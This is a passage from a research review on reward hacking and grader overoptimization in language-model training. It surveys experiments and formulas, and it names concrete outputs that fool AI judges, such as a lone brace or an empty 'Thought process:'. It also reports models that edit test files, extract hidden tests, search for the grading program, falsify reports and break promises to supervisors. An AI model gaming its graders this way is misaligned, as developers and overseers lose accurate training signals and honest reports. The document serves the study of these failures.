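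The outcome-only grader failed in a different way. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so nearly all its explanations got full marks, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The AI judge did no measurable harm in this single run. At first it scored explanations too high, giving them an average of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit the error. But the judge ranked explanations well, and the algorithm depends mostly on rankings within a group. The final score was 0.865, close to the exact grader's average of 0.871. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, while a program did the rest of the scoring. Judging the overall quality of an answer is much harder.

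Noise was more harmful than the previous experiments would suggest, and left the model worse than before training. However, randomly misreading features differs somewhat from making random errors in the score, because it penalizes good explanations more than padded ones and narrows the difference between them. If three of the ten features matter and each feature has a 15% chance of being misread, the score of an explanation that cites exactly those three drops from 1 to roughly 0.77, while the score of one that cites all ten drops only from 0.46 to 0.44. The training method also made a difference. With the same noise but no limit on the size of each update, the model's score collapsed to 0.083 in a small evaluation.

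Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and a second model. The sufficiency grader reduced the true score relative to the exact grader in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was much smaller than before, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Neither numerical precision nor the number of trained parameters explained the difference. They had also fitted a formula in which, for the same selection error, graders that overrate explanations do 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrate them. Overrating still did more damage in the repeat runs, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm. Of the 16 preregistered predictions for these runs that could be scored, nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error.

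On real public policies, where a minimal reason often has just one or two features, the model trained on the sufficiency grader still cited nearly everything. It nevertheless had the highest average true score, 0.779, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. A score may therefore fail to penalize the behaviour people object to even when a program can compute it exactly.

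### Which errors average out

A test suite or proof checker normally gives the same verdict each time it sees the same output, so its errors are systematic by definition. Most errors of an AI judge that always gives its most likely verdict are systematic too. The encouraging results for random noise therefore don't apply directly to most of the graders developers use. They apply only if the model can't find a pattern in the errors, which can happen even when the errors follow a fixed rule. When Egashira and colleagues had a grader pass any answer whose length fell within a certain range, most models never learned to hit the range reliably, and the main effect was slower learning.

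Errors with no pattern the model can exploit average out as long as the grader passes correct work more often than wrong work, though they slow training and sometimes lower the final score. Systematic rejections of correct answers are usually tolerable too, if the model can express a correct answer another way. Scores that are uniformly too high or too low are also usually tolerable, because they leave the ranking of answers unchanged.

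A model can exploit a grading error if something it already does occasionally gets incorrect work accepted nearly every time. Performance will probably plateau if the model can do this while still doing correct work, but may collapse if it does this instead of correct work. An average error rate can completely hide such a loophole. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that in real test suites with seemingly harmless average error rates, most undeserved rewards came from particular tasks that a researcher could have identified before training.

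## How training finds a grader's loopholes

A loophole can exist without a model ever exploiting it, as with the phrase "let me verify" in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The second premise therefore requires both a grader with loopholes and a process by which training finds them.

### How a loophole spreads

Suppose an AI judge compares answers to mathematics problems with an answer key, and sometimes accepts a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer. Some real judges do this. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model has actually written, so nothing happens until the model writes a brace. The judge then has to accept it. Finally, the reward has to stand out, because the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. In a group of eight answers of which a share q passes, each passing answer gets

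advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This version of the algorithm divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, so the advantages are slightly smaller than under the formula given earlier. The brace's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers to pass, and about 0.5 if five correct answers also pass.

Rewarding a brace makes the model slightly more likely to produce braces again. More braces lead to more rewards, so their use grows faster until they are common in most groups and no longer stand out.

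### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the first two conditions in a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewards that a loophole can expect to collect in one training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the model's answers that use the loophole before training starts. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that kind of output. With 256 answers per step, a loophole that the model uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. One that the model uses 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The second would look like the bigger problem in an audit of the judge alone, but the model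 is rewarded for the first more than twice as often.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge gave the only reward, and a rule-based checker that the model never saw served as the gold standard. They looked for 14 kinds of output known to fool judges, including the brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and bare assertions that the answer is correct.

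The original model hardly ever writes such outputs, and the researchers found only 19 cases in 174,760 answers. So they took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with the 14 outputs, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each output made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among three versions of the model. With the same judge, each output then had the same false-positive rate in all three versions, but the model's propensity to write it differed.

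The experiment consisted of 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. A loophole counted as exploited once it had raised the share of wrong but accepted answers by at least five percentage points, which happened in 12 runs. The loophole that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it ranked first on neither factor. The model never exploited a loophole that started below 1.92 rewards per step, although this threshold presumably depends on the training setup. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as one would expect if exploitation begins after a certain number of rewards. That number ranged from 234 to 804.

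Planting so many bad examples is artificial, so Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two planted outputs, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure was right about the first loophole in all six runs. Here are three of them.

| Run | Planted output | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
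|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of an expert analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| 1 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| 2 | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| 3 | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In the second run, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by the end, although its initial exposure was low. Training favours outputs that the judge accepts more often than the average answer in the group. At first the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both outputs could become more common. As braces filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, and only an output accepted more often than the average could still spread. Exposure predicts which loophole comes first, but training may later replace it with one that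 works more reliably.

### Hard problems and accurate judges

The same comparison with the average explains why difficulty mattered so much. Lyu and colleagues paired 12 runs on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, with 12 runs on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. The model exploited a loophole in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. Early in training, the more gullible judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

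A refined version of exposure takes this into account. Let p be the propensity, f the false-positive rate and a the judge's average acceptance rate at the start. The score is

p × (f − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

For a loophole with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 60%, this gives 0.02 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, but about −0.002 when it accepts 65%. In the second case the loophole does worse than an average answer, so training makes it rarer. But developers mostly want to train models on problems the models can't yet solve reliably, where the judge is likely to accept fewer answers and training is therefore more likely to reinforce the loophole.

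A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On a balanced set of the model's own right and wrong answers, one judge scored 93.3% and a fine-tuned version of it scored 97.9%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one of three. Newer and larger judges aren't reliably more robust. One with 35 billion parameters accepted the brace on 85% of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family never did.

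Blocking the loophole that the model had ended up exploiting also didn't help much. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected that loophole, and the model exploited another one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

The experiments have clear limits. All the runs used one small model, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of it. The false-positive rate alone separated exploited loopholes from unexploited ones fairly well, ranking a random exploited loophole above a random unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Most importantly, the model exploited nothing in the three control runs without planted outputs. The study is therefore good evidence about which loophole wins when a model already uses several, but not about how often a model comes to use one without help.

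### Loopholes that nobody planted

Sometimes models find a loophole without help. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes an agent trained to operate simulated phone apps. Some tasks asked it to look something up and send the user the answer, which an AI judge compared with a reference. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, until the judge could no longer assess them properly and passed them. One message was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events, but it contained a tangle of code for counting events and no name. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of messages.

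The agent probably didn't write anything so elaborate before training. If a little code in a message slightly raised its chance of passing, training could have led it to the full exploit in small steps, each common enough by then to earn rewards. An audit that measures the exposure of known loopholes would miss a path like this.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a similar problem when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four environments built with deliberate flaws. Models often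 learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

These cases show that exploitation can happen in ordinary training, but researchers are more likely to write up runs that went wrong. A controlled comparison on a real, flawed grader is better evidence of how much harm to expect.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports such a comparison, and its results are the best evidence against a strong reading of the second premise. For the paper, Chuyifei Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, changing only the tests. One version used the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

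About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the larger set, and the average training score was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set. But the weaker tests made little difference to what the models learned. On 292 other problems, where both versions were graded with the larger kind of test suite, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74).

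That effect is small, but so was the improvement from training. Both versions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and about 1.6 points on HumanEval problems, or roughly two points overall. The data are consistent with a true difference of 0.7 points, which would mean that the leaky tests prevented about a third of the possible improvement.

A program can fail the larger test set without being wrong, because those tests also contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed it, using written rules to excuse failures caused by faulty tests, invalid inputs, a different output convention or a time limit. This left 1,342 programs, or 47.6%, that had been rewarded despite being wrong. The share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules, and each revision lowered it. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.4% and 62.8%, the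 latter from a less careful audit.

Even so, wrong code made up a similar share of the rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning. Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 steps, and none of the 12 runs showed clear growth in that share. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for one of the models, but for the other, the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more often than not.

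The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 errors that the original tests persistently rewarded. Nine were at least as common among the wrong programs that passed before training as among those that passed after it. On the problem with the largest such leak, all 55 wrong programs differed, so the model hadn't settled on a trick. A search for typical signs of cheating found none.

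A calculation shows why the share might stay constant. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 6% are wrong but accepted, and 64% are rejected. The tests reward the first two groups equally. If training doubles the frequency of both, they become 60% and 12%. The model now writes twice as many accepted errors, but they are still a sixth of all accepted programs. The second premise therefore holds in the sense that training favors accepted errors over rejected ones, though it doesn't favor them over correct programs.

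In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, however, every passing program failed the larger test set, so all the positive reinforcement went to suspect code. Zhang also found that models trained on the leaky tests improved 1.6 points less on new problems whose original tests were leaky. But five problems accounted for most of this difference, and one of the other two models showed the opposite pattern.

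### Model size and length of training

In the two main experiments, a lone brace took over within 60 steps, while wrong programs that passed the tests hadn't become more common after 800. The main reason is probably that these are different kinds of loophole. A lone brace works on every mathematics problem and requires no ability, so the rewards it earns on one problem make it more common on all the others. A wrong program that passes three tests for one MBPP problem is useless for the next, so its rewards don't accumulate in the same way. A model that tries to solve the problem will also sometimes write a correct program instead.

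Longer training might still matter. Even if a judge accepted every one of the 19 unplanted outputs that Lyu and colleagues found, their combined exposure would be below 0.03 rewards per step. Their fitted formula for the start of exploitation is approximately

step = 281 / exposure^1.03,

which puts it after more than 10,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the 300 steps they tested, and a loophole so rare might disappear before it earned anything. Still, a run that shows no exploitation after a few hundred steps is weak evidence about one that lasts a hundred times longer.

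Larger models could be safer because they make fewer honest mistakes, so fewer of their wrong programs will pass by accident. They could also be more dangerous because they are better at finding flaws on purpose, as Rajan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 showed. Zhang limits the conclusions to small models and short problems. Zhang also cites a study of long agent tasks in which the gap between passing and being correct grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code.

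Exposure also measures only what a model does before training. A model that can work out what its grader checks might use a loophole it had never found by chance, so whether training produces such models matters for the second premise.

### Aiming at the grader's approval

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves like one that is trying to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is different from exploiting loopholes. A model might learn to skip difficult tests without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model might do excellent work if it believes that the grader will reward it.

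Their test changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which state that the grader prefers one coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write code in the style it associates with the grader, the model gives the grader's preference more weight than the leadership's. Teaching the grader's preference alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that aimed only to please users might infer that they liked the same style.

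The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The test used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model chose the grader's preferred style more often as training progressed, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The model's choices among those three changed much less.

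In the next experiment, the choice mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late checkpoint look better behaved. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

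Training on loopholes seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on one of the style choices. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

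The evidence that ordinary training has this effect comes from a single run, on mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents about honesty made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This could reflect a real difference between the models or their training, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could simply reflect a poor setup.

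More direct evidence comes from tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, in which the o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of the samples. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In August 2026 METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation would score them. A model can do these things even if it doesn't already use a loophole by accident, so estimates of exposure made before training could be far too optimistic.

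### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training even if the grader pays no attention to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. In the simplest case,

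change in the share of answers with the trait = covariance of w and s.

A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to get higher rewards. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these pass, compared with 40% of the others. If each update makes passing answers 10% more likely relative to failing ones, the first update raises the trait's share from 10% to only about 10.2%. After 100 such updates at the same pass rates, it is about 43%. The same pattern appeared in the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, where the reward never depended on the trait. Traits correlated with good answers spread, and those correlated with bad answers declined.

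Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a general framework for such changes. It predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, a trick that works on only one type of task has 1,000 chances to earn rewards in 1,000 training steps on that type, but only 10 if the steps are spread evenly over 100 types. A strategy that works everywhere has 1,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough.

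This argument gives good reason to think that varied training favours general strategies over narrow tricks, but weaker reason to think that the general strategy will be reward-seeking, because sincerely trying to do the task also works everywhere. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders reward something else, or where thinking about the grader helps a model guess what a vague task requires. Even Zhang's leaky tests never rewarded a wrong program more than a correct one. Better graders would reduce the advantage but do little to remove reward-seeking that had already developed, since the two strategies would then earn the same rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that could score about equally well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

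### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

So far the harm from a loophole has been wrong work on the task itself, but it can be broader. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training that rewarded a model for overt cheating also increased its misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards, which teaches the model to treat approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

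If that is right, developers can reduce the harm by removing the conflict, even if they can't close the loophole. One way is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable in this setting. Using the exploit then doesn't violate the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalized in undesirable ways.

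The explanation also suggests that this broader harm depends on the kind of error a grader accepts. The wrong programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them would do little to teach a model to associate reward with cheating. Rewarding a model for editing its test files would presumably do more. Zhang's experiment doesn't test for this broader harm, and measuring how often a model solves new coding problems would be unlikely to detect it.

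## True quality as optimization increases

The third premise is that as optimization increases, true quality stalls or falls while the grader's score keeps rising. Comparing a model before and after training is a poor test of this, because a model that ends up slightly better may have been much better halfway through. A proper test measures true quality at many levels of optimization.

### The first systematic measurement

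Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. They then optimized a language model against each of these smaller models, called proxies, and recorded how the gold standard scored the results.

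The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score closely follows

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d).

α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

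Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives until something fitted, which is normally weak evidence. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. β fell smoothly as models grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for how much.

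The size of the model being optimized mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model was likely to look for the grader's weaknesses on purpose.

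### A worked example

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The divergence there is d² = 6.25, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Samples (n) | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
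| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

Halving β doubles both the peak distance and the peak gain. Because the distance d grows so slowly with the number of samples n, the peak moves from 1,400 samples to about 200 billion, more than anyone would draw in practice. A moderately better grader can therefore make the decline irrelevant for best-of-n.

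Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, so it is more likely to reach the peak in true quality. Its formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 2.7 to about 20.

An imperfect grader starts losing possible improvement well before true quality peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no method can gain more than √2 × d when true quality among the original model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If quality is normal in the example, a perfect grader choosing among 1,400 answers would gain about 3.3. The imperfect grader gains 1.25, so most of the possible improvement is already missing at the point where quality is highest.

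### Why some curves fall and others don't

Drawing more samples shifts best-of-n towards answers with higher proxy scores. If average true quality keeps rising with the score, more samples keep helping. If all answers above a certain score are equally good on average, quality levels off. If the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than those slightly below them, quality falls.

True quality can therefore avoid falling even when the proxy is inaccurate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score and so ranks all answers correctly. Noise doesn't necessarily cause a decline either. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-n improves quality by exactly ρ times as much as it would with a perfect grader.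 With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is half as large at every n, but quality keeps rising as n increases.

The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation. They attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They interpret part of the shortfall in α as the effect of ordinary noise.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as optimization increases under best-of-n and similar methods: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. The paper's theorem states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. The result holds if average quality, plotted against the proxy score, also has at most one turning point.

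A fall in quality as optimization increases doesn't prove that the best setting has already passed. Suppose that answers in the top 0.1% of proxy scores are right, the rest of the top 10% are wrong, the next 40% are right and the bottom half are wrong. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. Real graders are unlikely to score answers this way.

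### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and shows that the frequency of very large errors can determine how true quality changes as optimization increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors are independent of it. The table shows the average quality of answers that reach a minimum score. In one column the errors have the same distribution as quality, and in the other the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

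| Minimum score | Quality with normal errors | Quality with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs once in 100 answers, while a quality above 5 occurs less than once in three million. Almost every answer that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary answer with a large error. Raising the required score only selects for larger errors, and average quality returns to its level before selection.

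A penalty on divergence doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same example, a model could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand. This would add about 2 to its average score but only about 0.006 nats of divergence. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, provided quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

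They examined two openly available reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. Producing the top-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have extreme errors that are easy to reach, though light-tailed scores don't strictly imply light-tailed errors.

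A grader with bounded scores, such as a test suite, can't have heavy-tailed errors. But its errors can still depend on what the model does, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, padding an answer to raise its score from a reward model may make the answer worse. If the errors of the reward models Gao and colleagues used were also light-tailed, this kind of dependence is the more likely cause of the decline they saw.

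### Resampling until the tests pass

A developer can also use a test suite by generating programs until one passes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, the tests pass all correct programs, and they pass a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the tests reject it and the developer tries again with the same odds. The chance that the accepted program is correct is therefore

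p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however many attempts the developer makes.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Accepted work correct if f = 5% | Accepted work correct if f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |

Making more attempts raises the chance that one will pass, but it doesn't make a passing attempt more likely to be correct. The ceiling on accuracy is lowest on hard tasks, where people most want to use many attempts. If only 1% of attempted programs are correct, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of an accepted program needs tests that pass only about one in 1,900 wrong programs. A sound proof checker with a correct specification accepts no wrong programs, so the ceiling is 100%.

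Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to judge whether those programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

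For a single task, true quality plateaus. Across a mixture of tasks, accepted work gets worse on average as the number of attempts grows, because the easy tasks are soon finished and only hard ones remain. Suppose 50 tasks have p = 50%, another 50 have p = 1%, and f is 5%.

| Maximum attempts per task | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
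| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| Unlimited | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

The number of correct programs never falls as the limit on attempts rises. But if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts, and a limit of 20 is no better than a limit of one. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When wrong programs did less harm, some models could use many more attempts, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

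Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the formula to tests that reject some correct programs. If the tests pass a share t of correct programs, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). Iyengar also found that f depends on the model that wrote the programs. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to pass. A developer who measures f with one model and then switches to a better one could therefore badly overestimate the ceiling.

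Taking a majority vote of several AI judges doesn't always raise the ceiling either. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones only from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. On harder science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgements raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions.

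### Newer models and executable tests

Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the best-of-n experiment on tasks where running a program gives its true score, which is the share of test inputs for which it gives the correct output. Learned graders estimated this score from the program's text without running it.

| Programs | Grader | True score as n increases |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | Simple learned | Rises from 0.08, peaks near n = 512, falls to 0.10 at n = 2,048 |
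| Very short | Execution | Rises from 0.08 to 0.83 at n = 2,048 |
| Longer | Simple learned | Levels off: 0.19 at n = 256, 0.18 at n = 4,096 |
| Longer | Stronger learned | Rises from 0.06 to 0.36 at n = 4,096 |

The execution grader was bound to do well because it was also the gold standard, so the learned graders are more informative. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the simple grader would also cause a decline on the longer programs, but it didn't. The stronger grader was still improving results at the largest n, although its selections went from 94% as good as the best available to 59% as good, so additional computation was increasingly wasted.

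They found the same kind of waste with real AI judges that read Python code without running it. A weaker judge's choices were 84% as good as those of a grader that ran the tests when there were two samples to choose from, and 73% as good when there were 32. A stronger judge's choices went from 86% to 82% as good, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither result shows that quality fell, because the best available program also gets better as the number of samples grows.

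Selection by real tests can keep improving true quality as optimization increases. Iyengar selected programs using the example tests that come with programming-contest problems, then used a fuller set of tests to check whether the selected programs were correct. The share of problems with a correct selected program rose from 2.9% with 4 units of computation per problem to 15.3% with 256 units. The example tests rarely accepted wrong programs, and most of the failures were on problems that none of the models ever solved.

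Reinforcement learning produced clearer declines. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP problems for 400 steps, using a simple, fixed reward model. The proxy score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the true score reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. By then the model was writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long. A small penalty on divergence did not prevent the decline.

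The reward model accounts for only part of that collapse. When the same model was trained on the real test results, its true score also fell, from 0.69 over its best stretch to 0.46 at the end. The gap between the two final scores, 0.46 and 0.06, is therefore a better measure of the harm than the fall from 0.62. The results come from one run of each kind, with a deliberately weak reward model.

AI judges can have the same effect in longer runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. A cheap judge gave the rewards, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from another company graded answers to a separate set of questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31% around step 240 and later averaged 28%, while the cheap judge's rose to 72%. On science questions,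 the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), quality fell almost from the beginning. A model trained on legal questions answered 50% of held-out questions correctly at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy score rose. Its divergence from the original model was only about 0.007 at step 45, so staying close to that model did not prevent the decline. By the end of training, 141 answers in a set of 320 had gone from right to wrong, and only four had gone from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

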